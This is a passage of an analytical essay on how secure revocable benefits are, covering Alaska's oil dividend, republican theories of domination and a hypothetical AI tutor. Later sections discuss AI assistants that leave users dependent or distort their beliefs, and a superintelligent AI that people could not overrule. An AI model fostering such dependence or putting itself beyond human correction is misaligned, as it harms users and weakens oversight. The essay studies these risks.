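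The British evidence fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account fairly well. Riots preceded the reforms of 1832 and 1867, and Earl Grey, who introduced the first, told Parliament that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927. Changing moral beliefs and rivalry between parties probably also played a part, and Acemoglu and Robinson accept that values mattered more when women got the vote. Their figures, which are uncertain, show British inequality falling by nearly a third between 1871 and 1901 without war, revolution, state collapse or plague. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in *The Intelligence Curse*, taken from a history of inequality, that large falls in inequality have only ever followed one of these.

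Two assumptions in the model matter a great deal for AI. The first is that the citizens can revolt. If automated police made a revolt hopeless in both years, owners who cared only about money would offer neither the payment nor the vote. The second is that nobody can take the vote back. This matters because the vote protects a payment only if it is harder to withdraw than the payment is. Acemoglu and Robinson defend the assumption by arguing that excluding people becomes harder once they have formed parties, but they also report that France took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, soon after granting it to all men.

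Having the vote doesn't guarantee a payment either. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (2013) points out that the rich can capture a democracy, or that democracy may mainly serve the middle class. It describes the evidence on whether democracies redistribute more than non-democracies as contradictory.

### Five ways to pay people

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank schemes for sharing AI wealth by how much control they give people over the machines and companies that produce it. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI and robots that can do essentially all human work. The table lists the schemes from least control to most, and the other columns show who can withdraw each benefit.

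| Scheme | Who could end the payment | How | What recipients could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | The donors | Stop giving | Shame them |
| Universal basic income: the state pays everyone cash | The legislature, sometimes the executive | Repeal the law or leave the money out of the budget | Vote, protest, or sue if they have an entitlement |
| Sovereign wealth fund: the state owns shares and pays out the dividends | The government | Spend the income on something else, or sell the shares | Vote, protest, or sue if the law protects the fund |
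| Universal basic capital: each person owns shares | Whoever controls the company, or the government | Withhold dividends, issue new shares, tax or seize them | Vote as shareholders, sell, or sue |
| Owned capital with off switches | Anyone who can seize or disable the switches | Force, hacking or a new law | Shut the machines down |

Philanthropy could in theory last forever if each owner gave because the others would refuse to deal with anyone who didn't. But the owners could quarrel and end the arrangement, and the recipients would have no part in the dispute. Trammell and Ho say they know of nobody who proposes relying on this. They discuss it because a basic income might rest on a similar understanding among the wealthy once citizens' work had lost its value.

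A wealth fund has a practical advantage over a basic income paid from taxes. If an AI company moves abroad, the government may lose the tax, but a fund that owns 10% of the company still receives 10% of its dividends. People who own shares directly have the same advantage, and they don't need the state to pass the money on.

Control over capital is different from security of income. A basic income written into a constitution and enforced by courts could be safer than non-voting shares in a company whose directors never pay a dividend. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that control has several dimensions. A democratic state that voted its fund's shares aggressively might give citizens more influence over companies than millions of scattered shareholders would have.

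People could also use a basic income to buy shares. One argument for giving them shares directly is that many would save too little, having grown up in a world where they could always work. Another is that widespread ownership protects everybody, including people who would not have bought shares, from a few owners having too much power.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents from a sovereign wealth fund since 1982. Voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution. At least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues go into the fund, and nobody can spend the principal without another amendment. A statute sets total yearly dividends at about half the fund's average annual income, split equally among eligible residents.

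In June 2016, Alaska Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut funding for the state's annual dividend from an estimated $1.362 billion to $695.65 million. *The Latest Oil-to-Cash Battleground* (2016), from the Center for Global Development, noted that many people had assumed politicians would never dare to cut a payment that went to nearly every voter. Oil had fallen from around $110 a barrel in 2014 to $26 in early 2016, according to PBS, leaving a deficit of several billion dollars. The legislature had still approved a full dividend, but it did not override the veto, which would have taken three-quarters of its members.

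A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the legislature permanently commit the fund's income to dividends, outside the yearly budget and the governor's veto. The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). Alaska's constitution generally forbids reserving state revenue for a particular purpose, because its framers wanted each legislature and governor to control spending. The court held that the exception for the Permanent Fund covered money paid into the fund but not the income it earned, so the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding" with everything else. The U.S. Supreme Court had similarly valued flexibility when it let Congress stop Ephram Nestor's pension.

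The formula is still in the statute, but legislators have ignored it since. The payment figures below come mainly from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*, and the formula amounts come from court papers and press reports.

| Year | Paid to each person | Under the formula | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | $2,072 | 100% |
| 2016 | $1,022 | about $2,000 | 51% |
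| 2018 | $1,600 | about $2,900 | 55% |
| 2025 | $1,000 | about $3,800 | 26% |
| 2026 | $1,200 | about $3,800 | 32% |

The 2026 figure includes $200 that legislators added for energy costs (KSTK, 2026) after war with Iran raised oil prices and the state's revenue. The payment has never stopped, and in 2022 it reached $3,284. But the first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, and prices have more than tripled since.

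Alaska's politicians used the money for state government rather than keeping it for themselves or giving it to a small elite. The fund now pays for 50% to 60% of state operations in an ordinary year, according to the Chilkat Valley News, and Alaskans pay no state income tax. Legislators weigh the dividend against schools, as Bohrer (2025) explains in *Alaskans get money every year from the state’s oil wealth fund*. Walker also argued that smaller dividends would let the fund grow and keep paying out. These are respectable reasons, but a cut of $1,000 per person takes as much from a poor family as from a rich one of the same size. Bohrer describes a single mother in Fairbanks who spent most of her family's three dividends on a $2,600 heating fuel bill.

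Cutting the dividend hurt the politicians who did it. Walker had been one of the country's most popular governors, and the veto began a long decline in his approval, according to Alaska Public Media's *Gov. Walker suspends campaign for reelection in AFN announcement* (2018). He took much of the blame even for two later cuts that the legislature voted for. He abandoned his campaign in October 2018, although a three-way race and his lieutenant governor's resignation that week had also hurt him. Mike Dunleavy won after promising voters $6,700 each, a pledge that turned the race into a vote on the size of the cheque, according to the Watson Institute's *What if we just give people money?* In 2020 the president of the state senate and another senior senator lost their Republican primaries to supporters of the full dividend, the Anchorage Daily News (2020) reported. But some incumbents who favoured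 bigger dividends also lost, KTOO reported in *Primary night leaves Republican incumbent lawmakers behind in several races*.

Punishing these politicians did not restore the full dividend. Dunleavy proposed it in all eight of his budgets, and the legislature rejected it every time, according to the Juneau Independent. The Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *Transaction Change Detail* (2026) records that in 2026 he asked for $2.366 billion in total, the state house voted for about $1,500 a person, and the final budget provided $1,000 a person. Voters seem able to protect some dividend, but not the full statutory amount.

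Cutting the dividend may also weaken voters' response to the cut. *Cash Transfers and Voter Turnout* (James, Rivera and Smith, 2022) estimates that a 10% larger dividend raises turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 percentage points. The cheques arrive about a month before election day, so a cut may lead some of the people it hurts not to vote.

Alaskans had full political rights when they lost half their dividend, which is evidence that a benefit can be withdrawn even from people with plenty of influence. A sceptic could answer that Alaskans could have amended the constitution to protect the dividend and have not done so, perhaps because they also want the state to fund schools. Either way, the cuts gave no one much leverage over individuals, since everyone eligible gets the same amount. That protection depends on keeping the grounds for exclusion narrow. Alaska already denies the dividend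 to people for years in which they are in prison for a felony, and a government that wanted obedience could add other grounds.

### Why rich countries pay people who do not work

The best reply to the intelligence curse is that rich countries already support millions of people whose work employers hardly value. Trammell and Ho point out that essentially every developed country makes large payments to the poor, the disabled and especially the old, and they see no law of nature that would stop these payments from continuing indefinitely. A rich citizen who cheats on her taxes faces a legal system funded by other taxpayers, who pay partly because it would catch them too.

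This is good evidence that people don't have to be economically useful to receive an income, and the Gulf states are further evidence. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work, but the state's benefits go mainly to citizens, whose labour the economy needs much less. If benefits depended on the value of people's work, most would go to the foreigners.

Pensions do less to show that payments survive when recipients have no bargaining power, because pensioners have some. Old people vote, usually at higher rates than the young. Their working children would have to support them if the state didn't. Workers also expect to grow old, so if they vote to cut pensions, they cut their own. The origins of state pensions also suggest that bargaining power matters. Britain introduced them only after most working men had the vote, and Bismarck introduced them in Germany when he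 feared the labour movement.

If AI did nearly all the work, these protections would mostly disappear. Today a working majority supports a minority that it expects to join, whereas a small minority of AI owners would then support everyone else. Those owners would not expect to need the payments themselves, and recipients would have no working relatives. Recipients could still vote, and there would be many more of them, so the security of their payments would depend heavily on how well democracy survived.

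A fairer test is how states treat dependent people who have neither votes nor powerful relatives. Most rich countries support orphans and people with severe intellectual disabilities, mainly because voters think it right. That supports Trammell and Ho's view, although the voters who insist on it do have power. Foreign aid supports their view less. Rich countries have given it for decades to people who cannot vote in their elections, but the amounts are small, and in 2025 the Trump administration cancelled most programmes of USAID, the American aid agency, within about two months. Even people who can vote can lose payments. Alaska once paid a monthly bonus to older residents, and the state supreme court upheld a governor's veto of the money although a statute required the payments.

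If AI made an economy ten times as large, paying everyone today's average income would take only a tenth of output, and owners might give that up without much resentment. Drago and Laine answer that greed and rivalry between states have no natural limit. They also doubt that countries would pay foreigners a basic income, and excluding foreigners would leave out most people in countries without their own AI companies.

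Existing transfers show that goodwill, habit and law can support people who do not work, at least while most voters work or expect to need help themselves. Nobody has yet seen whether goodwill, habit and law would be enough without those voters.

### How secure are owned shares?

Owning shares gives people a firmer legal claim than receiving a payment. A government can stop a basic income by leaving it out of a budget, but in the United States it must pay compensation if it seizes property. It can still tax the property, and courts rarely treat a tax as a seizure. A 90% tax on dividends, for example, would take most of the income but leave citizens owning their shares.

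Companies can take value from shareholders too. Suppose citizens together own 600 million of an AI company's billion shares. If the company sells a billion new shares to its managers for almost nothing, the citizens' stake falls from 60% to 30%, and they lose their majority and half their dividends. Shareholders with votes could block the sale if enough of them voted, but people with non-voting shares could only sue.

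Owners may also give up their shares voluntarily. In the early 1990s Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people who needed money sold theirs cheaply, and a small group came to own much of the country's industry. Trammell and Ho note that a government could restrict sales to prevent this. The restriction would protect people from selling too cheaply, but would also stop them from selling their shares in a company they distrusted.

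All these protections depend on courts and legislatures, which is why Trammell and Ho consider off switches. In a strike, workers put pressure on an employer by withdrawing their labour. If robots did the work, citizens who owned some of the robots could switch them off instead. They would lose income while the robots stood idle, as strikers lose their wages, so the threat would work best if many people acted together.

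Trammell and Ho offer this as an extreme illustration of the principle, and warn of "immense risks" if someone does it badly. Anyone who could shut down a power station alone would have leverage over everyone who relied on its electricity. Requiring thousands of owners to agree to a shutdown would reduce that danger, but it would also give a government more time to disable the switches.

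## Is the power to withdraw a harm if it is never used?

Suppose a company gives schoolchildren a free AI tutor. Leila, who is 14, has used hers for three years. The tutor is worth 100 to her. Her fallback is a crowded class and some old textbooks, worth 40, and she would lose another 5 by switching back, so her withdrawal loss is 65. The company has promised nothing and could end her access tomorrow. But the company's owner is devoted to the project, and the chance of withdrawal in any year is 1 in 10,000. Her expected loss is only 0.0065 a year.

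Philosophers disagree about whether Leila has a legitimate complaint. If she doesn't, revocability matters only because providers sometimes withdraw benefits or threaten to. If she does, a provider may have a power that nobody should have to live under, even if it has never done either.

### Living under a kind master

The best-known argument for Leila's complaint comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy. It takes its idea of freedom from ancient Rome, where a slave with a kind master might do as he pleased, but only because his master let him. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, holds that someone dominates a person's choice if they can interfere in it more or less at will, whether or not they ever do. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it with a worse one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. One of his examples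 is an employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions but lets her say what she likes. She speaks freely only because the employer allows it, so on this view she lacks liberty.

For Pettit, such a power is a serious wrong only if it extends to a person's basic liberties, meaning the choices that matter for living well in her society and that everyone can exercise at once, such as speaking, moving house or making contracts. The law protects these liberties well enough if people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. It is debatable whether using an AI tutor is a basic liberty. But Pettit accepts that the list of basic liberties changes with technology, and the case for including the tutor would be much stronger if schools had dismissed their teachers because every child had one.

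Frank Lovett, in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), treats domination as a matter of degree with three ingredients: dependence on a relationship, an imbalance of power within it, and arbitrariness, which is the absence of effective rules that everyone concerned knows about. He measures dependence by everything a person would expect to lose by leaving, which is closer to the withdrawal loss than to just the burden of moving. His account explains why an electricity company may dominate its customers less than an AI provider dominates Ben, the translator with no good alternative. The customers depend on the company more, but the law specifies when it may disconnect them.

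### Is it only a matter of risk?

Ian Carter, in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), and Matthew Kramer, in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), reject the idea that unused power reduces freedom in itself. On their view, a person's freedom depends on what others are likely to prevent her from doing. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower all his neighbours but spends his life foraging and meditating. Kramer holds that the neighbours are no less free for living near him.

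The disagreement is easiest to see by splitting the risk of withdrawal into two parts. The numbers are again invented.

| | Devoted owner, no legal limits | Indifferent owner, strict legal limits |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the owner wants to cut Leila off this year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance that it succeeds if it wants to | Certain | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that Leila loses the tutor | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

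Carter and Kramer's view implies that Leila is about equally free in both cases, while republicans think she is much freer in the second. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, deny that they ignore probability. They want interference to be as unlikely as possible in every situation, including one where the owner turns hostile, however improbable that is.

One objection to the view that freedom depends only on the chance of interference is that a slave could then make himself freer by flattering his master, which seems absurd. Carter and Kramer have a good answer, which is that a slave who has to flatter his master in order to go out is not free to go out without flattering him. Flattery makes one combination of actions safer while leaving others closed, so their view doesn't imply that it makes him free.

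A more practical difficulty is that nobody can know the risk from a devoted owner very precisely. Owners change their minds, and companies change owners, as Twitter did before it restored Donald Trump's account and as Character.AI is about to do. This is a strong reason to want legal limits, which can survive a sale when an owner's devotion usually can't. But Carter and Kramer can accept this, since it only means that the true risk is higher than 1 in 10,000.

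Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit take a position between the two in *Disadvantage* (2007). They argue that how well someone's life is going depends partly on how secure it is, so two people with the same income and health are not equally well off if one of them could easily lose both. Insecurity does harm before any loss occurs, because it causes anxiety, makes planning difficult, and leads people to protect one part of their life by putting another at risk. For example, a worker might neglect an injury to keep a job. Their account explains much of what is wrong with precarious benefits without appealing to masters and slaves. But on this account Leila has little to complain of while her access really is secure and her family doesn't worry about it.

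### Power or inferiority?

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Niko Kolodny argues that republicans have misdescribed what is wrong with slavery, and that people object to being set beneath someone else in a social hierarchy. As Pettit explains the view, one person can be inferior to another by being under their power, by having less power over third parties, or by receiving less respect for no good reason. The inequality has to show in the relationship. For example, the stronger party might use or welcome the power, or the weaker one might feel afraid, or grateful that the other has not used it. The inequality matters less if it is brief, limited to one part of life, or easy to escape.

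Kolodny's view fits some uncomfortable features of charity. If the company asked its pupils to write thank-you letters to its founder, many parents would dislike it even if they were sure the company would never withdraw the tutor. The risk of losing the tutor does not easily explain that dislike.

Pettit objects that goodwill removes inferiority too easily on Kolodny's account. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If Torvald were entirely well-meaning and regretted having that power, Kolodny's complaint would apparently disappear, although the law would be the same. A second objection is that the weaker party could end the inferiority by becoming defiant, which seems to make victims partly responsible for their position. The first objection is stronger for revocable benefits, because a provider's pleasant manner does little to protect someone with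 a lot to lose.

### Is cheap exit enough?

Robert Taylor, in *Exit Left* (2017), accepts that domination is the problem but thinks republicans rely too heavily on rights and voice. He would prioritize making exit easy, by promoting competition and helping people with the costs of leaving. If Leila could move to a rival tutor worth 98 at a cost of 1, her withdrawal loss would fall from 65 to 3, and the owner would have almost no hold over her, without her having to win a case or persuade anyone.

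In *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, Ingham and Lovett (2019) reach a similar conclusion about an ideal market. An employer who threatens to fire a worker over her clothes has no power over her if she can immediately get an equally good job elsewhere. But they point out that real workers often can't do this, and they also recommend public provision for basic needs and stronger collective bargaining.

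Being able to leave easily does little for Ben, who has nowhere good to go, and it did not help customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 when the US government had it switched off. Rights are most valuable when leaving doesn't help, so Taylor's priority of exit over rights seems right for ordinary AI subscriptions but wrong for a benefit that only one provider can supply.

None of these philosophers discusses a tutor like Leila's, but their views seem to have the following implications.

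| View | Does Leila have a complaint today? | What would help most? |
|---|---|---|
| Pettit | Yes, if the tutor affects a basic liberty | A legal check on the owner |
| Lovett | Yes, and it grows with her dependence | Known rules, or a better fallback |
| Wolff and de-Shalit | Very little, unless her family has to guard against the loss | Keeping her access secure |
| Carter and Kramer | Almost none | Keeping the risk low |
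| Kolodny | Only if someone treats her as an inferior | Equal standing, or an easy escape |
| Taylor | Yes, if she has no good alternative | A rival tutor |

### Threats, offers and reliance

Republicans don't regard all deference as a sign of domination. Lovett and Pettit mention someone who defers to a colleague because he has the deciding vote on her pay rise. Her reason to please him doesn't come from any power he has to interfere with her. But an employer who can fire a worker for her opinions does have such a power. The question for revocable benefits is whether losing one is more like being refused a rise or being fired.

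Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) distinguishes threats from offers by comparing a proposal with the normal and expected course of events. The proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of refusing worse than they would otherwise have been, and an offer if it makes the consequences of complying better. "Expected" covers both what people predict and what morality requires, which can differ. If a master who beats his slave every day proposes to skip a beating in return for a favour, this is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how the master ought to behave. Nozick suggests using whichever course of events the recipient would prefer. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat.

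He applies the same rule to a drug dealer who normally sells to an addict for $20 and one day refuses unless the addict beats someone up. The dealer has no duty to supply drugs, but his proposal is also a threat because the addict prefers the usual arrangement. If a stranger had proposed the same exchange, it would have been an offer.

Reliance can therefore turn an offer into a threat. Suppose the tutor's owner wants pupils to share their private diaries as training data. When Leila was 11 and had no tutor, "share your diary and you can have a tutor" would have been an offer. After three years of free use, "share your diary or lose your tutor" is a threat by Nozick's test, because she would have kept the tutor in the normal course of events.

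Leila's reliance on the tutor may also have increased how much she would give up to keep it. When she started, her town had a homework club, so her best alternative was worth 60 and she would have given up at most 40 for the tutor. The club has since closed for lack of pupils, and she would now lose 65 if the tutor were withdrawn. This resembles the hold-up problem between companies, except that Leila never made an investment she could have protected with a contract.

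A neighbour who has driven someone to work for free every day for a year might say that she will stop unless he pays for petrol. Nozick's baseline test counts this as a threat, but it hardly seems wrong. Whether a threat is wrong must also depend on things like what the person demands and whether she encouraged the other to rely on her. Petrol money is closely related to the lift, but a child's diary has little to do with teaching her algebra, so Reich's proposal that conditions on welfare should be relevant to its purpose would also separate these cases.

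A provider might try to prevent reliance from shifting the baseline by stating in its terms that the service may end at any time. This weakens the moral claim to continued service, but it has less effect on what people predict. After years without a withdrawal, they will reasonably expect the service to continue regardless of the terms.

### Keeping quiet to keep the benefit

The moral claim that unused power is wrong in itself is separate from the strategic claim that people change their behaviour to keep a benefit. Researchers can test the strategic claim empirically, and it could be true even if Carter and Kramer are right about freedom.

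Suppose Leila's father wants to criticise the company at a public meeting, and speaking is worth 1 to him. He thinks there is a 2% chance that the company would respond by cutting Leila off. His expected loss from speaking is 2% of 65, or 1.3, so he says nothing. Now suppose one family in 200 speaks out anyway, and the company cuts off 2% of those families' children and nobody else. Only 1 in 10,000 pupils would then lose the tutor.

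Withdrawals can therefore be rare because users are cautious rather than because the provider is restrained. Carter and Kramer's view can accommodate this, because the father is less free to both speak and keep the tutor than he is to do either alone. They and republicans then disagree only about cases where the provider would not withdraw the benefit whatever people did.

Ingham and Lovett propose a test that makes the moral claim depend on behaviour too. They ask what would change if it became common knowledge that the powerful party was not the type to interfere, meaning that everyone knew it, everyone knew that everyone knew it, and so on. The power dominates if anyone would then act differently, but otherwise it does not, because people can ignore the possibility of interference. Their example is a husband with the legal right to stop his wife from taking a job. She may be certain that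 he would never use it, but the right can still change her life, because employers who are less sure might not bother to recruit her, and she might not train for work that she expects nobody to offer.

The test offers practical ways to look for domination by AI providers, such as asking whether schools keep spare teachers in case the tutor disappears, or whether parents avoid criticising its owner. But if everyone became so complacent that they took no precautions, learning that the owner would never withdraw the tutor would change no one's behaviour, so by this test the owner would no longer dominate anyone. Yet Leila would be more exposed than before, because her school would have no spare teachers. Pettit's version avoids this problem because it requires the owner to know about his power but doesn't require Leila to notice that she is dominated.

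The evidence for the strategic claim is much stronger when threats are explicit than when they are unspoken. In Kentucky, many unemployed people stopped claiming benefits soon after a letter told them to attend employment services. Leila's father has received no such letter, and a study of people like him would have to find out what they would have said if their access had been secure.

### What if a majority can repeal the entitlement?

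Even if the tutor were made an entitlement, which is the obvious republican remedy, a majority could repeal that entitlement, just as Congress abolished the main American welfare programme in 1996. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) develops this kind of worry into an objection to the whole republican theory of freedom.

Simpson imagines a slave with three kind masters. No master is strong enough to interfere with the slave alone, but any two could do it together. Republicans say that one master's kindness doesn't make a slave free. Kindness is also all that protects this slave, so Simpson concludes that the three masters together dominate him. A republican could reply that a group that has not formed has no power. But republicans also say that the state would dominate its citizens unless they could resist it, which they can do only by acting together. If groups that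 have not formed have no power, then the state dominates everyone. If they do have power, then countless possible groups dominate each individual, so nobody is free in either case.

Lovett and Pettit answer that people who could act together in theory often can't in practice. Suppose any two residents near a park are strong enough together to overpower a woman who jogs there. Even if both wanted to attack her, they would be able to do so only if each knew that the other wanted to and they had an obvious plan. Sounding out a neighbour about an assault is risky in a healthy society, so most pairs never get that far. In a café in the segregated American South, by contrast, the white customers all knew that the others would help to throw out a Black customer, so they dominated him even if they left him alone.

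A model by Ingham and Lovett shows why wanting to act is not enough. Suppose two residents would each gain 5 from driving a stranger away, but it takes both of them to do it. Each loses 2 by joining in. If both act, each ends up with 3. If only one acts, he loses 2 and the stranger stays. So neither will act if he expects the other to stay at home, however much he dislikes the stranger.

This reply works well for joggers but much less well for entitlements. Democracies set up institutions so that large numbers of people can act together. Voters who want to repeal a benefit can learn from elections how many others agree, get a plan from a party, and have a legislature carry it out, so they don't have to sound out their neighbours in secret.

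Republicans therefore need a separate account of why a legislature's power to repeal is tolerable. Pettit argues that citizens can limit the state by keeping the right to leave the country, requiring the state to treat like cases alike, and controlling who makes the laws and how people can challenge them. These limits are adequate if someone who loses from a decision has good reason to think it was tough luck and would have happened even if nobody in power was hostile to her. Alaska's cuts to its oil dividend probably pass this test, since they applied equally to everyone and paid for public services. Congress's decision to stop the pensions of deported former Communists, including Ephram Nestor's, almost certainly fails it.

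He also denies that the people as a whole become a new master. They can act together only in ways for which they have a ready plan, such as voting or protesting against abuses. Drivers, for example, can jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but they can't launch a joint attack on cyclists because they have no ready plan for one. But voting is also a ready plan for electing politicians who have promised to abolish a benefit. Ingham and Lovett are more willing to concede that the people could be a master. They observe that popular control moves discretion from officials to majorities without eliminating it, and suggest that republicans might have to accept some domination and weigh it against the value of being able to change the law.

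It is unclear how much protection is enough. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, thinks republican freedom may be possible but finds its protection requirement too vague to say for certain. Simpson concludes that people are free only if enough of their fellow citizens have the virtue to leave them alone. He is right that no law can entirely replace this virtue, since an entitlement lasts only while enough people are willing to keep it. But it still matters how many people have to turn against Leila before she loses her tutor. At present, one owner could cut her off privately in an afternoon. Under a statute, a majority would have to act in public, and if the law required equal treatment, their own children would lose the tutor too.

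### When an AI system makes the decision

If the company lets an AI system decide who keeps the tutor, it is not obvious who would be dominating Leila. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, list domination among the ways an AI system's dealings with people can fall short of meaningful benefit, but Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that algorithms have no will and therefore cannot dominate anyone. Replacing officials with algorithms might even make people freer by removing the officials' discretion and the effects of their moods. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, points out that Sparks and Jayaram attach a condition. If a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, customers must be able to challenge the result, or the algorithm may just carry out the will of its makers.

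Hamilton argues that technology companies and the people who run them hold most of the power. They can influence what users do and think without being accountable to those users, and they operate across borders and change their products faster than governments can regulate them. Hamilton is right when the company writes the rule and the AI applies it. Hamilton is also right when the AI judges each case but the company can reverse its decisions, because Leila then keeps her tutor only as long as the company accepts the result.

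If nobody could reverse the AI's decisions, it would matter whether the AI had a will of its own. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it reliably pursues a goal as circumstances change, guided by its picture of those circumstances. He is writing about organisations, not AI, but an AI system that works out its own plans for unfamiliar situations seems to meet his definition. A program that cancels accounts after 90 days without use probably does not. Kolodny's view is harder to apply to an AI agent, because he thinks a person can be inferior only to another human being. On his view, Leila would have no complaint of inferiority against an AI that nobody controlled, even though she would have less chance of changing its mind than of changing the founder's.

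Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to a superintelligent AI that wishes humanity well. Sparrow argues that people living under it would still resemble the pets of a kind owner, and would have good reason to pander to it in case it changed its mind. Even if it consulted people and did as they asked, they would not be free unless they could also overrule it, and a much more intelligent system could presumably stop them from doing so.

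One reply is that designers could make the AI incapable of wanting to harm people. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and adds that making its motives permanent would also make any mistake in them permanent. He concludes that people who take superintelligence seriously have strong reason to halt research that might produce it. Someone who thinks only risk matters would disagree if the AI were certain to stay benevolent, since its subjects would then be like the gentle giant's neighbours. But that certainty would be much harder to get for a new kind of mind than for a giant whom people had watched foraging for years.

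People can still keep the power to overrule an AI that runs a tutoring service. The company could let parents appeal to a panel of people with authority to restore access. The panel would have discretion of its own, so parents would also need published rules that bind it and some way to replace members who ignored those rules.

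## How an AI's objectives could count people's ability to leave

An appeals panel could help Leila, the schoolgirl with the free AI tutor, only after the AI had decided to cut her off. By then, how much she lost would depend on whether years of lessons had taught her to study alone or left her unable to. Developers shape those lessons through the tutor's alignment target (the goals, values or rules they train an AI system to act on). A target of satisfying users as they are today doesn't account for how well they could manage without the system.

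### Why satisfied users may be unable to leave

As part of training an AI assistant, developers ask people which of two answers is better, train a preference model to predict those choices, and then train the assistant to give answers that the preference model scores highly.

Ana and Ben, the two translators, both value their AI service at 100, so they would presumably rate it equally well. But if the provider withdrew it, Ana would lose 15 and Ben would lose 90. Ratings reflect the value of the benefit, but not the fallback or the cost of moving. An assistant that gave Ben a finished translation every morning could get better ratings than one that made him write the first draft, even as his ability to work alone declined.

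Ratings also come from people the AI has already influenced. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that when an AI system helps shape what people want, satisfying their expressed preferences cannot show whether it respected their agency or got them to comply by changing what they wanted. If Ben no longer wants to translate unaided, his ratings will not show that he has lost anything.

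Kanwal and Tran suggest several limits on how an AI may change a person. For instance, the AI should keep the person's future options open when it is unsure what they want, and the person should endorse the result when looking back. But someone has to choose when the person looks back. Ben would probably endorse his years with the service if asked before he lost it, but might regret them if asked the day after.

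Ratings of real conversations fit this worry. *Who's in Charge?* found that users of Anthropic's Claude gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's words and come to regret it. Users can penalise a harm they have noticed, but they can easily overlook that their fallback has weakened until they need it.

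The same study tested a standard preference model on 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. Picking the answer the model scored highest, out of up to 32, didn't much change how often answers were disempowering. On this evidence, ordinary training doesn't reliably discourage assistants from disempowering people, though it may not encourage them to either.

### Measuring what people could achieve

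Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a very different target. Their AI would try to increase people's power to attain a wide range of possible goals, without guessing which goals they actually have. They build a human-power metric in steps:

1. A person's capability for a goal is the chance that they would attain it if they tried, reduced if it would take a long time. It runs from 0 to 1.
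2. Their individual power is log₂(C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …), where each C is their capability for one goal.
3. The power of a group is −log₂(2^−I₁ + 2^−I₂ + …), where each I is one person's individual power.
4. The AI combines different times and possible futures in a similar way, so that a bad outcome counts for more than it would in an ordinary average.

Power is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of goals a person can attain for certain. Someone who can attain any of 16 goals for certain has 4 bits. The calculation squares the chance of attaining each goal, which gives reliable options more weight. Two certain goals give 1 bit, whereas four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits, because 4 × 0.5² = 1 and log₂ 1 = 0. The calculation also allows for people's mistakes, so an option that hardly anyone could find or use adds little.

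The third step makes the metric penalize inequality. Two people with 4 bits each have a group power of 3, but if one has 6 bits and the other 2, their group power is about 1.9. With the formula as written here, if two people have 1 bit each, nothing the AI gives one of them can make up for taking the other's only bit.

Heitzig and Potham derive the form of these formulas from conditions they think any such metric should meet, though several numbers in the formulas remain a matter of choice. They want the AI to maximise the metric only "softly", usually but not always taking the best-scoring action, because the metric or the AI's picture of the world may be wrong. Their proposal is theoretical, and they analyse small invented situations and leave experiments to later work.

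In the first step, the AI calculates a person's capability by assuming that it will act as it plans to. This matters for revocable benefits because, if the AI plans to keep helping Ben, a goal he can reach only with its help counts as much as one he could reach alone. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to teach people useful skills, but they say that reducing dependence on the system would need "additional tweaks".

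### A worked example

The examples below use invented numbers. They apply the metric to one person at a time, over a single step, with its other parameters set to 1.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Goals attainable with the AI | 16 | 16 |
| Power with the AI | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| Goals attainable without it | 4 | 1 |
| Power without it | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Score if the AI is sure to keep helping | 4 | 4 |
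| Ordinary average with a 10% chance of withdrawal | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Heitzig and Potham's score with a 10% chance of withdrawal | 3.62 | 2.68 |

While the AI is sure to keep helping, Ana and Ben look equally powerful. Once it allows for withdrawal, the score is −log₂ of the expected value of 2^−power. For Ben this is

−log₂(0.9 × 2^−4 + 0.1 × 2^0) = −log₂(0.15625) ≈ 2.68

Withdrawal happens only one time in ten, but it accounts for 0.1 of the 0.156 in the brackets. That is why the gap between Ana and Ben is almost a full bit, compared with 0.2 in the ordinary average.

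This result depends on how the designers describe the risk. They might instead lower Ben's capability for each assisted goal from 1 to 0.9. His power would then be log₂(1 + 15 × 0.9²), or 3.72 bits, and Ana's would be 3.78. The fallback now barely affects the score, because the formula treats the loss of each goal as a separate small risk, even though a single withdrawal would take away all 15 of Ben's assisted goals together. An AI's objective could therefore allow for withdrawal and still give almost no weight to what people would have left afterwards.

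### Can the metric count leverage?

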